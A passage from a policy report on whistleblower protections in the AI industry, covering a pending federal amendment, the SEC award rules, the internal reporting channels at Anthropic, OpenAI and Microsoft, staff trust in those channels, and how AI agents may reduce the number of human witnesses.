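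The bill has not left committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still arguing over other parts of the defence bill in November. Until Congress releases the final text, nobody outside the negotiations can know whether it includes the amendment.

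The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a successful case if the penalties exceed $1 million. For someone in Kokotajlo's position, a 10% award would match $2 million in lost shares only if the SEC collected $20 million. The programme brought in more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, according to Beri and Baker. But the engineer's report would have to involve securities law. It might do so if the company had told investors that it never trained on business customers' chats, and this mattered to them because those customers might leave. Otherwise the report would not qualify, although one about Nate's fake automation rate would. Amazon's payment over children's Alexa recordings fell outside the programme because it came from a consumer privacy case.

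### What the companies' own policies offer

An internal report can stop a violation faster than any regulator, and it doesn't require the employee to reveal secrets to outsiders. But internal reporting policies vary a lot in what they cover.

| Company | What its published policy or statement covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with anonymous reporting | Leaves other legal violations to separate policies |
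| OpenAI | General concerns about wrongdoing | Early version ran through the legal team and gave few details on protection |
| Microsoft | Its frontier AI framework and AI governance more broadly, with anonymous reporting | The statement alone doesn't show how well the channel works |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains its rules for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI notes that the company's whistleblowing policy for breaches of those rules uses software from an outside company, NAVEX, and may also be open to research partners. The engineer's report about customer chats would fall outside the whistleblowing policy. Anthropic says it handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published when AIWI did its review. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two other channels, an emergency alert for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting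 safety improvements, but neither seems designed for a report like the engineer's.

OpenAI's early policy was broader, but Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised it for sending reports through the legal team that would also defend the company. A company's lawyers may investigate honestly, but employees have reason to hesitate before reporting to them. OpenAI has since updated the policy, according to Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*.

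Microsoft lets employees raise concerns about AI governance through its existing channels, with protection from retaliation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 75% for a "strong speak-up culture" largely on the basis of this written promise. That seems generous, since a written promise doesn't show that employees dare to use the channels.

Some companies told the Future of Life Institute that their whistleblowing staff can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). Those are the right powers, but the companies are again vouching for themselves. An outsider could learn more from how many reports a company receives each year, how many it upholds, and how many of the people who made reports still work there a year later.

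### Whether staff know and trust the channels

There is little good evidence on this. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a study in which 82% of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings, and attributes their silence to fear for their reputations. The figure is worrying, but someone who says nothing in a meeting may still write to a manager afterwards or use an anonymous form. The figure also doesn't show how many workers at the leading AI companies know the formal procedure for raising concerns.

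AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know about their companies' policies. It is now running an anonymous survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey asks about barriers to speaking up and how companies handle concerns. Participation is voluntary, so employees with bad experiences may be overrepresented, and those most afraid may not respond.

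In six AI cases with named whistleblowers, AIWI found that all had tried internal channels before going outside, and that some change at the company followed each time. One was Shane Jones, who warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft kept the product on the market but later updated some of its safety features. These cases can't show how often internal reports work, because problems that are fixed internally rarely become public.

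### Mistakes, secrets and small teams

An insider can be wrong. The folder of chats might contain conversations the company wrote for testing, or the engineer might have misread the contract. Laws that require only a reasonable belief protect people who make honest mistakes, and investigators can check the files before accusing anyone. Insiders can also clear a company, as Builder.ai's former employees did when they disputed the rumour about its 700 engineers.

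Companies reasonably object that they can't let each employee decide which secrets to share. A well-meaning researcher who sends a technical document to an outside evaluator might reveal a method that competitors would pay millions for. A confidential route to a regulator is a better answer than a general right to publish, if the regulator has staff who can understand the report. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that California's attorney general is hiring an AI expert.

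Anonymity offers little protection in a small team. Suppose an engineer reports a training run and quotes a message that went to six people, two of whom have since left. The company has four suspects, and it may know which of them objected to the run at the time. A regulator can help protect the engineer by asking for a broad set of records instead of the one message, although that takes longer and gives the company more chances to hide something.

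Many of the people who see how a system works are not employees. Nate's call-centre contractors, for example, knew more about its automation than most of its employees did. SB 53 protects only employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that the proposed defence bill amendment would also cover contractors. Federal contractors' staff already have some protection if they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), but this doesn't help someone who labels chats for a private AI company.

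As AI agents take over more of the work, fewer people may be left to report violations. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then about 64% with 50 people, and about 6% with three. These figures are only illustrative, because real colleagues influence each other. But a company that replaces a team of 50 with three engineers and many agents loses most of its potential witnesses. The agents may leave detailed transcripts of their work, which could be better evidence than anyone's memory, but an investigator would have to know the transcripts existed and get them before the company deleted them.
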